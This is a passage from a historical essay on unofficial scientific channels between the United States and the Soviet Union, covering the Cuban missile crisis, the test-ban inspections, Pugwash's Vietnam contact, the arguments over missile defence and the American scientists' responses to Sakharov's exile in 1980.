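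The contact influenced only Washington. Kennedy mistakenly believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, and this helped persuade the Americans that Moscow would agree to remove its missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. The mistake turned out to be useful, but it could just as easily have led them into danger.

In his second letter, broadcast on Saturday morning, Khrushchev also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That night the president sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy repeated the offer not to invade Cuba and secretly promised that the Jupiters would be removed. On Sunday Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Dobrynin later tried to get the secret promise in writing. According to an introduction to the Russian Foreign Ministry's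 documents on the crisis, he delivered a draft agreement on 29 October, and Robert Kennedy sharply rejected it the next day.

In this back channel through officials, unlike the one between Scali and Feklisov, each man knew that the other spoke for his government, and the ambassador's report went straight to the people making the decision.

### Rotblat's emergency meeting

In his 1972 history of Pugwash, Joseph Rotblat described what he did as its secretary general during the week of the missile crisis. He called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists in London, and for several days he was on the telephone almost continuously to Washington and Moscow. He wrote that the highest authorities in both countries quickly approved the meeting. The settlement made it unnecessary a few days before it was due to start. Rotblat admitted that nobody could say how useful the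 meeting would have been, but he thought that the arrangements themselves proved the channel's importance.

This is plausible. Kraft and Sachse note that the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat was also a friend of Topchiev, who still led the Soviet group. (Topchiev died of a heart attack that December.) Soviet scientists needed permission to travel, so Moscow's agreement to send them would mean that someone with authority had made the decision during the emergency.

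The American approval is harder to interpret. An American professor did not need the president's permission to visit London, and Rotblat did not say who gave the approval. It may have come from Kennedy himself or from an adviser who saw no harm in the idea. Approving a meeting is also much less than asking scientists to carry a message.

Rotblat's account rests on his own word. Kraft and Sachse explain that documents may be scarce because the leaders of Pugwash, worried about confidentiality and espionage, did sensitive business in person or by telephone. That would account for a gap in the archives, but the gap doesn't support his story. The lunch on 26 October is a reason for caution, because two participants with no obvious doubts about their memories gave opposite accounts of it, and the cables didn't fully support either. Nobody has yet checked Rotblat's telephone calls against Soviet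 or American records in the same way.

### The missiles in Turkey

A British newspaper made a much bolder claim in February 1989. It said American scientists had urged negotiations while Kennedy was under pressure to attack. They had then used British colleagues in Pugwash to send Moscow an offer to withdraw the missiles in Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba.

Rotblat was the person best placed to know about such a message and would have had reason to be proud of it, but he made no such claim in his history. The documented offer went from Robert Kennedy to Dobrynin. By then no scientist was needed to suggest or deliver the idea, because Walter Lippmann's column in American newspapers on Thursday 25 October had proposed exchanging the two sets of missiles, and Khrushchev had demanded the exchange by radio on Saturday morning.

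The newspaper article's date may help to explain its claim. For years American officials denied that Kennedy had traded away the Jupiters. At the Moscow conference in January 1989, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's former speechwriter, admitted that he had edited the explicit bargain out of Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. The article appeared two weeks later. It was right about a secret offer on Turkey but may have credited the wrong messengers. A scientist may have suggested a trade to a Soviet colleague during the crisis, since many people had the same idea, but that would not have been an authorized offer, and there is no evidence that Kennedy made one through Pugwash.

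Russell's admirers have made a similar claim for him. In a letter of 26 October he suggested that Khrushchev might abandon the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and ask the Americans for a matching gesture in Turkey, Iran, West Germany and Britain. Seckel argues that Khrushchev's demand about Turkey the next day must have come from this letter. But Russell had proposed giving up an alliance, while Khrushchev asked for an exchange of missiles, as Lippmann had suggested on 25 October.

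The evidence gives some support to Rotblat's account of a planned meeting but none to the story that Pugwash carried the Turkish offer. British Pugwash still tells visitors that links between American and Russian Pugwash scientists served as an unofficial channel between the governments during the crisis. That description is fair only if it means that the scientists were in touch, because no one has identified a government message that they delivered.

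In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, which gave them even less reason to send urgent messages through private individuals.

### Why the number of inspections mattered

On the day Khrushchev backed down, Kennedy said he hoped governments could now turn to ending the arms race, according to a discussion at the JFK Library's *On the Brink*. A test ban was the obvious place to begin, but negotiators had failed for years to agree on one.

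The difficulty was detecting underground tests. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but one in a deep shaft sends out seismic waves that distant instruments may not be able to distinguish from those of a small earthquake. The American and British governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as espionage.

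On 27 August 1962, while the Cambridge conference was in session, the Western governments submitted two draft treaties in Geneva (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). One would have banned all tests and required inspections. The other would have banned tests everywhere except underground, and so needed no inspectors.

American scientists returned from the London conference with a clearer idea of the Soviet objection. Several of them spoke at a public meeting at Harvard that autumn, which Bevard reported for the student newspaper in *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference*. The biologist Matthew Meselson explained that the Russians relied on secrecy to make up for having fewer missiles than the Americans. The physicist Bernard Feld described a proposal under which inspectors could send home only the word "yes" or "no" and would then have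 to stay in the country until disarmament was complete. These ideas concerned disarmament in general, but the same fear of spying held up the test ban.

Simple arithmetic shows why the two sides haggled over small numbers of inspections. If distant instruments leave *N* tremors a year unexplained, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that they visit the test site is *n*/*N*. With 50 unexplained tremors, three inspections give a 6 per cent chance and eight give 16 per cent. If a government conducted five secret tests, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of the sites would be about 28 per cent with three inspections and 60 per cent with eight. These numbers are illustrative, and real inspectors would improve their chances by picking the most suspicious tremors.

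Better instruments can also improve the chance by reducing *N*. If they had cut the unexplained tremors from 50 to 15, three inspections would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding a single test, a better chance than eight inspections had with 50 tremors. A government unwilling to admit more inspectors could offer more instruments instead.

### Black boxes

American and Soviet scientists at the London conference proposed doing this with automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". Each station would contain recording instruments in a sealed case that nobody could open without leaving a trace. The host country would look after the site, so no foreigners would need to live there, and an international body would periodically collect the instruments and read the records. The stations would record tremors at much closer range than instruments outside the country, and the scientists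 hoped they would greatly reduce the need for inspections.

The proposal suited an unofficial meeting, where scientists could treat it as an engineering question. They also had the right expertise, since the Soviet delegation that summer included the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko.

Soviet negotiators took the idea to Geneva before the end of the year, and Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy about it on 19 December. He was ready to accept three automatic stations on Soviet territory and proposed sites near Kokchetav in Kazakhstan and near Bodaybo and Yakutsk in Siberia. Soviet aircraft could carry the sealed instruments to and from an international centre, he wrote, but foreigners could take part in the deliveries if necessary, with precautions against spying. He also offered two or three inspections a year in earthquake-prone areas of each nuclear power's territory.

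This was a real change, because the Soviet government had rejected all compulsory inspections since late 1961. The scientists' proposal had gone from a conference in London to a letter between heads of government in about fifteen weeks, but its part in the change is uncertain. Khrushchev had just come through the missile crisis and had other reasons to want an agreement. He may have taken up the black boxes because they convinced him, or because he had already decided to change his position and found them convenient.

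### Two or three, or eight to ten

Khrushchev said he believed that his offer met American requirements. In his letter he cited a conversation in New York on 30 October, in which the American negotiator Arthur Dean had supposedly told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that there must have been a misunderstanding. The only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten.

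Scientists may have contributed to the confusion. Jerome Wiesner, by now Kennedy's science adviser, had also discussed the subject with Evgenii Fedorov, whom he had come to know better through Pugwash. In American accounts of their conversation, Wiesner suggested that the Soviet Union might open with an offer of three or four. The Americans could answer with a higher number, and the two sides could meet in between. If Fedorov reported only the lower number, Moscow would have mistaken a suggested opening offer for the number the Americans would finally accept.

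Khrushchev complained about this to Cousins in April 1963, when Cousins visited him on the Black Sea with Kennedy's knowledge. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections on the understanding that this would bring a treaty, and had looked foolish when the Americans asked for more. Cousins took the complaint back to Kennedy. The historian Allen Pietrobon, whose work Kraft and Sachse cite, has traced Cousins's role as an unofficial courier between the two leaders from October 1962 to August 1963.

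Khrushchev's grievance may well have been sincere, but he did not need Wiesner or Dean to suggest three inspections a year. Soviet negotiators had offered that number in July 1960 and kept to it until they rejected compulsory inspections altogether. He also had a motive to blame the Americans, since his colleagues could see that he had made a concession and received nothing for it. American remarks probably influenced his choice of three less than his expectation that the United States would accept it.

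Dean and Kuznetsov also came away from their official conversation with different numbers, so private diplomacy was not solely to blame. Wiesner was a White House adviser when he spoke to Fedorov, and a Soviet listener could reasonably have thought he was passing on the president's terms. Mentioning a number unofficially is useful only if the listener knows that no government has committed to it, and listeners can more easily miss this when the speaker is well connected.

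A clearer conversation might have spared some ill feeling, but it would not by itself have produced an agreement on inspections. The Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections in February 1963, and the Soviet government would not accept more than three. The two sides had also not agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search. Kennedy had to consider whether the Senate would ratify a treaty with so few inspections.

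### The treaty without inspections

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which was essentially the more limited of the Western drafts of the previous August. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and initialled the treaty on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it came into force in October. The treaty required no inspectors or black boxes because it still allowed underground tests.

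British Pugwash says that the 1962 London conference, where scientists developed the black box, influenced the treaty. But the black boxes were meant to monitor underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. They were proposed for a comprehensive ban, which the governments failed to reach. The partial ban that the governments chose instead had already been proposed in Geneva before the conference opened.

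Some historians still give the scientists credit. Kraft and Sachse quote Kai-Henrik Barth, who regarded Pugwash as a source of ideas that shaped foreign policy, particularly the 1963 treaty. A weaker version of this view is defensible. Six years of conferences had made the problems of detection familiar to scientists on both sides, and the black box gave the negotiators something new to discuss in the winter after the crisis. The talks might have lapsed without it. But the fright of October 1962, public alarm about fallout and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China also favoured a treaty, and no one has separated the scientists' contribution from the effects of these. The idea of the black box outlasted the negotiations of 1963, and American scientists set up seismic instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986.

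### How the channels scored

The table applies the four tests to the private efforts of 1962 and 1963.

| Episode | Contact | Access | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's emergency meeting | Yes, by telephone | Probable, but only on Rotblat's word | No known message | None, since it never met |
| Russell's telegrams | Yes, with both leaders | Good in Moscow, poor in Washington | Yes, in Khrushchev's public reply | Unproven |
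| Dartmouth and Cousins | Yes | Yes, to both leaders | Yes, mostly after the crisis | A prisoner's release; a possible part in the test ban |
| Black boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Khrushchev's December letter | Helped to shape a Soviet offer, but not the final terms |

Pugwash did better on access and use in these months than it had over Berlin, but mainly outside the week of greatest danger.

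## The Vietnam War and the invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1964–1979

The teletype link of 1963 joined Washington to Moscow, but the United States had no such link with Hanoi, the capital of communist North Vietnam, whose government it had never recognised. In early 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North and sent large ground forces to fight the communist insurgency in South Vietnam. The two governments had no ordinary way to talk, and third parties made hundreds of attempts to bring them together, according to *International Peace Initiatives* (2024). One of these attempts came out of a Pugwash meeting.

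The war damaged American relations with Moscow less than Rotblat's remark about interrupted official relations suggests. Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin was willing to pass American terms to Hanoi.

### Two Frenchmen and an American offer

North Vietnam refused to talk until the Americans stopped bombing unconditionally. The Americans would stop only if they knew that talks would follow, or that Hanoi would send fewer men and supplies to the South. Hanoi regarded giving either assurance as accepting a condition.

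Henry Kissinger attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967. He was a Harvard professor who advised the State Department on Vietnam, and he had been at the 1961 Pugwash conference at Stowe. Two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, offered to act as go-betweens with Hanoi. The State Department lists Aubrac as a director of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, though historians usually call both men scientists. Pugwash connected them to Washington, but they could reach Hanoi because Aubrac was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president.

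Their private status also helped. Earlier that year President Charles de Gaulle had vetoed a similar mission by a former colonial official, mostly because he doubted that Johnson wanted peace, but he quietly approved this one. The U.S. defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was losing faith in the bombing and pressed Johnson to try the contact, which officials code-named PENNSYLVANIA. Johnson agreed, though he expected it to fail as earlier efforts had.

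Marcovich and Aubrac were in Hanoi on 24 and 25 July. According to the historian Robert Brigham, in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*, they brought a proposal that the United States would stop bombing in return for a confidential assurance that North Vietnam would stop infiltrating key areas of the South. Once Hanoi had acted, the Americans would freeze their combat forces at existing levels and peace talks could begin. Ho received his visitors mainly as a courtesy, and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, did the talking. He said that his government could not negotiate under bombing, but that the Americans need not announce a halt publicly. Aubrac came home thinking that an end to the bombing would be enough to start talks, while Marcovich thought that some secret messages might have to come first.

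### The August message

Kissinger met them in Paris on 17 August with a new offer that Johnson had approved. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduces it. The United States would stop the air and naval bombardment of the North on the understanding that this would promptly lead to productive discussions, and "would assume" that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt while the discussions lasted. Since a complete halt would be hard to hide, the Americans also suggested that they might only reduce the bombing during secret talks. Kissinger explained that taking advantage meant any increase in the movement of men and supplies into the South, so Hanoi could keep supplying its forces at the existing rate.

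The draft offer made the halt conditional with the word "if", which the go-betweens thought would put Hanoi off. They suggested another phrase, which Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". He recommended the change and Washington accepted it, according to the State Department's *286. Editorial Note*. The note is a rare official record of private intermediaries changing the text of a government's proposal.

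On 19 August, on McNamara's instructions, Kissinger promised a noticeable change in the bombing around Hanoi for ten days from 24 August, to protect the two men on their next visit and to show good will. American aircraft then bombed the Hanoi area heavily on 21, 22 and 23 August. By Brigham's account, they flew more than 200 sorties on the day the Frenchmen were due to leave Paris, more than on any earlier day of the war. Officials said bad weather had delayed raids planned for earlier in the month. But Brigham found that Johnson had approved an escalation on 18 August, and had approved one target because he would not want to do so once talks had begun.

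Hanoi refused to give Marcovich and Aubrac visas. Mai Van Bo, its representative in Paris, told them that the bombing made the trip too dangerous, so on 25 August they gave him the message to send by cable. For the next two weeks he kept asking them to stay in Paris. Washington extended its restriction on bombing around Hanoi by three days. On 4 September Bo told them that it would have been simple to answer if the raids of 21 to 23 August had not happened.

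Marcovich twice offered help from the wider Pugwash network. He suggested that Bo might prefer to meet someone less close to the American government, such as the physicist Bernard Feld. Bo said he wanted permission to see Kissinger. Marcovich then offered to bring Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet academy, to Paris to vouch for the channel. Bo replied the existing arrangement was satisfactory. He wanted to know what Washington would do, so a scientist's independence did not appeal to him.

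On 11 September Bo handed over Hanoi's rejection of the offer. Despite the change of wording, Hanoi described the American proposal as a halt to the bombing "under conditions", and it called a message delivered after such raids an ultimatum. It also demanded the withdrawal of American troops. The exchanges continued into October, but Bo never met Kissinger.

### Why it failed, and what McNamara made of it

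Brigham believes that the raids ruined a real chance. He thinks they let the hard-liners in Hanoi argue that the Americans were not serious, and the hard-liners went on to launch the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam in January 1968. Bo's complaint on 4 September supports this, though the bombing would also have been a convenient excuse for a diplomat whose government was undecided.

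*International Peace Initiatives* suggests that the North Vietnamese were stringing Washington along while they prepared for Tet. The party leader, Le Duan, had told fighters in the South not to depend on negotiations, according to a captured document that reached an American reporter in mid-1967. The reply of 11 September fits this reading better, because its first objection was to conditions of any kind, which Hanoi had already opposed before the August raids. The raids prevented the Frenchmen's second visit and made it easier for Hanoi to say no. It is much less likely that Hanoi would have said yes without the raids, although the North Vietnamese records that might settle the question are still mostly closed.

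The messengers were not to blame for how little the channel achieved. American officials worried in general that intermediaries heard what they wanted to hear, and *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4* judged the Romanians, who ran another channel, very poor reporters. It found that Marcovich and Aubrac plainly wanted the bombing to stop but saw no sign that this had coloured their reports, and it praised Kissinger's skill. The main message was also in writing, which helped because the two sides could not remember it differently, as Dean and Kuznetsov had remembered their conversation about inspections. Even so, the study concluded that the channel had produced little except a clearer account of what the Americans meant by "no advantage". Washington then undid that clarity by explaining the phrase differently to the Swedes and the Romanians.

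McNamara gave the channel more credit than did the analysts of the Pentagon history he had commissioned. British Pugwash quotes him as saying that it laid "the foundation for the start of the negotiations" that opened in Paris in May 1968. The claim has some merit. Johnson made the August terms public in a speech at San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, and they remained the basic American position through the winter. On 31 March 1968 he stopped bombing most of the North without a promise from Hanoi, and Hanoi agreed to a meeting. This partial halt resembled the cutback suggested in the August message. But the Tet offensive, Johnson's troubles at home and further contacts through the Romanians and Italians came between the message and the halt. McNamara had also championed the channel in 1967 and later joined Pugwash, so he was not a disinterested judge.

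PENNSYLVANIA did well on three of the four tests, but its effect was small. Two governments at war used it for months at the highest level. It produced a temporary limit on bombing around one city and a formula that Johnson later adopted in public. It did not lead to talks, and it could not stop Johnson from approving raids that undercut his own message.

### The argument against missile defence

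Millionshchikov mattered more in another offshoot of Pugwash, a small group of American and Soviet scientists who met privately on disarmament from 1964, apart from the large conferences. He led the Soviet side, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side. Their most important subject was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles.

The Americans in the group argued that such defences would make an arms race worse. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and believes that all 100 must be able to land to deter an attack. Its rival builds 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one missile. On average 50 missiles now get through, so the first country builds 50 more. Both countries have then spent a great deal, and an average of 100 missiles can still get through.

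But the first country cannot be sure how well the interceptors work. If it fears that they will stop 90 missiles, it will build 90 more instead of 50. If they then stop only 50, 140 missiles will land, and the rival will be worse off than if it had built no defence.

In this example, the defender needs two interceptors, on average, to cancel one extra missile, so the attacker can keep up cheaply unless a missile costs more than twice as much as an interceptor. Engineers were also learning to put several warheads on one missile, which lowered the attacker's costs further.

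Missile defences also raised fears of a first strike. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop a retaliation by the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. If the rival first destroyed 70 of the original 100 missiles on the ground, its 100 interceptors would face only 30. Each side could therefore mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack.

Many Soviet officials found the case against missile defences perverse, since interceptors destroy weapons and protect people. Nikolai Talensky, who had heard Western arguments at Stowe and Cambridge, defended such systems in a Moscow journal in 1964. Johnson and McNamara also failed to persuade Kosygin when they made the case to him at Glassboro in 1967.

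### Did the scientists change Soviet minds?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The scientists have a better claim to credit for this treaty than for the 1963 test ban, because it put into practice what they had argued for.

The best evidence that these channels changed anyone's mind concerns Millionshchikov. According to British Pugwash, he argued for Soviet missile defences at the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. He later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year, and he announced his opposition at the 1969 conference in Sochi. He was worth persuading because he helped run the Soviet academy and presided over the parliament of the Russian republic. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet group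 in depth, emphasises Pugwash's role in preparing the treaty. Kraft and colleagues write that he traced ideas across the Iron Curtain and asked who in the Soviet Union had the power to act on them.

The dates make it uncertain whether Millionshchikov influenced the Soviet decision to discuss missile defences. The Sochi conference took place a month before the strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki, but the Soviet government had already agreed to discuss missile defences, as its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had announced in June 1968. Millionshchikov's public statement therefore came after the change in policy. If he influenced the decision, he must have done so in private, probably in the year between Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro and Gromyko's announcement.

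The Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change course. In a public speech in September 1967, McNamara made the same argument about the arms race and announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence. The Soviet Union could now trade its own programme for limits on a richer competitor's, whatever its scientists thought about stability. Its interceptors around Moscow were expensive and could not have stopped a large American attack.

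The study group's most likely contribution seems to be that it left people in Moscow who had worked through the argument for several years and could explain why a ban on defences was not a trick. Kraft and colleagues note that Kissinger, who negotiated the treaty for President Nixon, later acknowledged the work of Pugwash, but this general acknowledgement does not show that Pugwash changed the Soviet position on missile defence. Compared with Szilard's plan for Berlin, though, the scientists' argument had a traceable route to a senior Soviet figure, and the eventual agreement matched it closely.

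### August 1968

Troops from the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 to end the Prague Spring reforms. Johnson had been about to announce a visit to the Soviet Union and the start of strategic arms talks. He cancelled the announcement, and the talks did not open until November 1969.

Pugwash went ahead with its annual conference in Nice three weeks after the invasion and held the next one in Sochi, in the Soviet Union, in October 1969. Both took place within the fifteen months for which the governments put off their arms talks. This is a clear case of contact between scientists continuing through a break in official business. It is weaker evidence that the contact was useful, because the talks that Johnson had called off resumed through ordinary diplomacy under his successor.

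The superpowers' scientists could keep meeting after the invasion because their positions were secure, but Czechoslovak scientists lost the standing that had made them useful participants. Pugwash had met in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in 1964, when the biochemist František Šorm was president of the country's academy. Šorm opposed the invasion and lost the presidency in 1969, during a purge that removed many reformers from scientific institutions. A list of conferences held does not show these losses.

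The exchange between the American and Soviet academies also continued, as it had through the Berlin crisis, and according to the National Research Council, it deepened in these years. Visits of up to a year became common in the late 1960s, and during that decade the academies began to hold joint workshops on subjects such as mathematics and the earth sciences. The American academy reacted more strongly to Sakharov's exile in 1980 than it had to the occupation of Czechoslovakia.

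### Growth under détente

In the early 1970s the two governments pursued détente, a policy of relaxing tensions, and made science a prominent part of it. Kissinger, who by then ran much of Nixon's foreign policy, promoted eleven intergovernmental agreements on science and technology. One of them, on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, grew out of discussions between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and led to hundreds of exchanges. The governments chose the two academies to lead the physics programme, which brought leading physicists together for more than ten years.

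The academies' own exchange grew alongside these agreements to a peak of 167 person-months a year in each direction, and came to include engineering, science policy and the social sciences. Even at that peak, only about fourteen Americans were in the Soviet Union at any one time, and as many Soviet scientists were in the United States.

By 1977 the American academy wanted to know whether the exchange was still worth having alongside the much larger government programmes. It appointed a panel, led by the economist and former White House adviser Carl Kaysen, that surveyed more than 100 American participants. The panel found that American science had benefited substantially, but that the less tangible gains were worth more. The exchange had widened the international scientific community and let Americans keep up with Soviet research. The panel thought the Americans had probably taught more than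 they had learned, but it expected the exchange to become more equal. It was not very worried about losing military technology, because most of the work was basic research. It also valued the exchange as a way for Americans to protest about human rights abuses.

The academy had appointed the panel that made these favourable findings, and the findings rested on the views of people who had chosen to take part. The panel also listed "contributing to détente" as an objective of scientific exchange. That was a good argument for funding in 1977, but it gave critics a reason to cut the exchange if détente failed.

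The channel became sturdier in some ways as it grew. More scientists on each side personally knew scientists on the other, and the academies kept their individual exchanges separate from Kissinger's agreements, so the visits would not automatically end if a government let those agreements lapse. But the American side depended on funding from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. When the foundation cut the budget, the exchange shrank to 50 person-months a year in the early 1980s, less than a third of its peak.

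## Afghanistan, Sakharov's exile and the early 1980s

Two events within a month of each other damaged scientific relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the last week of December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and replaced its government. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and become the country's best-known dissident, publicly criticised the invasion. On 22 January 1980 the Soviet authorities seized him and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

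President Jimmy Carter's administration cut official scientific contacts because of the invasion of Afghanistan. American scientists reacted more strongly to Sakharov's exile. The NAS suspended its joint meetings with the Soviet academy in response, which it had not done over Berlin, Vietnam or Czechoslovakia.

### Washington and the invasion

On 7 January 1980 the American government told Moscow that it was postponing three high-level meetings, on agriculture, housing and health. It also held back a piece of experimental power equipment that American engineers had built for tests at a Soviet institute. The equipment was worth $10 million, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*.

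Thomas Pickering, an assistant secretary of state, described the new policy at a joint hearing on 31 January, which Congress published as *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). American agencies now had to submit every event planned under the eleven détente-era agreements to the State Department for review. Officials turned away a Soviet delegation on science policy because a deputy minister was to lead it. They let in Soviet specialists on fire-resistant buildings and on the biological control of pests, and six American cancer researchers could still go to the Soviet Union.

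Pickering said the U.S. government was deliberately maintaining a low level of activity to keep the system for exchanges working. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, added that the government had restricted particular events and left the agreements in place. The policy denied Soviet officials the prestige of high-level visits but was easy to reverse.

In 1968 President Johnson had called off a summit over Czechoslovakia but left scientific contacts alone. By 1980 science was a more obvious target, because Kissinger's agreements had made it a public symbol of good relations.

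### The academy and Sakharov

Sakharov was a foreign associate of the NAS. When the Soviet press campaign against him intensified in September 1973, the academy's president, Philip Handler, cabled Moscow that harassing or detaining him would severely affect relations between the two countries' scientists. Handler later thought the warning had given Sakharov some protection. It also made it hard for the academy to do nothing in 1980, because inaction would have shown that the threat had been empty.

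Handler was in Beijing, negotiating an exchange with the Chinese academy, when he heard the news. At the hearing he called the invasion "clearly the event of transcending global importance" of the two. He announced that the academy would defer its bilateral seminars and presented this as agreement with State Department policy, so the responses to the two events overlapped at first. He left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. One of his officials told The Harvard Crimson that the academy was neither encouraging nor discouraging such trips. But when a scientist about to leave for the Soviet Union asked Handler what he would do in his place, Handler said he would not go.

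The academy's governing council formalised the policy in late February and tied it to Sakharov. The council voted ten to three to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. At least some of the three dissenters apparently wanted firmer measures, such as a year's suspension, as Nature reported in *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The first event affected was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

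Handler would not boycott a larger meeting, the Scientific Forum in Hamburg, which brought together scientists from the 35 countries that had signed the 1975 Helsinki agreement on security and human rights. The head of the Soviet delegation had asked him to keep to scientific subjects. Handler told Congress that the science was only an occasion to raise human rights, and that staying away would spare the Soviet delegates having to listen. After two weeks the delegates agreed that respect for human rights was one of the foundations of better scientific cooperation, but their statement did not mention Sakharov.

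### The argument over a boycott

In *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, asked scientists to sign a pledge to take no part in official bilateral exchanges with the Soviet Union until Sakharov was free. It also polled all 1,280 members of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS). Within about eight days, 260 had replied. Three-quarters of them chose the pledge, and half would also have supported cutting off all federally funded exchange.

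The pledge therefore had about 195 supporters, or 15 per cent of the academy's members, and people who felt strongly were probably the quickest to reply. Such support from eminent scientists was still unusual. The academy's council had seen the results before it voted.

The federation made an exception for personal contacts and for talks about war and peace, including Pugwash. It argued that such talks could become more important as the cold war got worse. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and veteran government adviser, signed the pledge. Three years later he was discussing space weapons with Soviet scientists, which the pledge allowed.

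Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist who had emigrated and was teaching in New York, wanted a broader boycott. He thought Western supporters of détente were wrong to assume that friendly gestures strengthened the doves in Moscow against the hawks. In his view, Soviet doves were simply the officials who most feared Western retaliation, so every friendly gesture made them look foolish. He proposed that scientists suspend all contacts for a fixed period, such as a year, and then decide whether Soviet behaviour justified resuming them.

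David Apirion, a microbiologist at Washington University in St Louis, spent a month in the Soviet Union on the academies' exchange in 1980. He openly visited people the authorities had barred from emigrating, and he raised their treatment at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. The authorities jailed him for a night. According to Doel, Apirion concluded that political officials ran Soviet science, that full members of the Soviet academy were extremely privileged, and that visitors could learn little because the system was so secretive. He never took part in the exchanges again.

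Apirion's moral objection was stronger than his scientific one. The Americans whom the Kaysen panel surveyed in 1977 had reported substantial benefits, and Press told Congress that Soviet information on nuclear fusion had saved the United States up to two years of experiments and about $10 million. But a scientist could accept that these benefits were real and still refuse to be the guest of an academy whose presidium had censured Sakharov on 28 January.

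Other scientists thought a boycott would hurt the wrong people. Kip Thorne, a theoretical physicist at Caltech, continued his ten-year collaboration with Vladimir Braginsky of Moscow State University on detecting gravitational waves. He told Physics Today that links between individual scientists were the strongest and "least noisy" channel between the two countries, and that they mattered most when other channels were breaking down. Defenders of contact also pointed out that Soviet scientists in general had played no part in Sakharov's exile, and that visitors could meet dissidents. Two American groups were planning a conference that April in the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, a physicist whom the authorities would not let emigrate.

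A group of American paleoclimatologists, who study the climates of the distant past, had already accepted an invitation to a joint symposium in Siberia in July 1980. Their leader, John Imbrie of Brown University, asked whether they still wanted to go. One refused on principle but also saw some physical risk. Another wanted to make "a small personal protest". Others were more worried by anti-Soviet feeling at home, or wanted to keep up their personal contacts. The State Department unofficially offered the group a way to withdraw, but four of them went.

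The two camps agreed about how the Soviet government had behaved but disagreed about whom a refusal to travel would affect. Handler told Congress that American scientists travelled as volunteers, while the Soviet authorities chose who could go abroad and ordered institutes to receive approved guests. Moscow therefore could not easily dismiss a protest by individual Americans as government policy, but the Soviet scientists who lost a visitor had usually had no say in their government's decisions.

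The boycott may have helped to protect Sakharov from expulsion from the Soviet academy. The FAS feared that the academy would expel him at a meeting on 4 March, and published its poll a week beforehand. Expulsion required a two-thirds vote, and the federation heard that some senior Soviet scientists planned to stay away in case Western colleagues ostracised them afterwards. The academy never expelled him, though its members had their own reasons not to set such a precedent. Sakharov still remained in Gorky for almost seven years.

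### The talks the academy exempted

In May 1980, three months after suspending new initiatives with the Soviet academy, the NAS created CISAC to hold private talks on arms control with Soviet scientists. Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech, led the 16-member committee. According to the National Research Council, the NAS exempted the talks from the suspension because it considered them to be of the highest importance.

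The council's history attributes the talks to growing fear of nuclear war after the invasion of Afghanistan and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. But the idea was older than either event. Handler told Congress that he and Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet academy, had tentatively agreed in Moscow in September 1979 to form an arms control working group. The invasion did make such talks more urgent, since Carter responded by asking the Senate to delay ratifying the latest treaty on strategic weapons.

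The exemption fitted Handler's purpose for the moratorium, though it looks inconsistent. He had told Congress that there should be no high-level, visible contacts. Closed talks gave the Soviet academy very little of the public recognition that came with a joint symposium, and they concerned a danger that Sakharov himself had spent years warning about.

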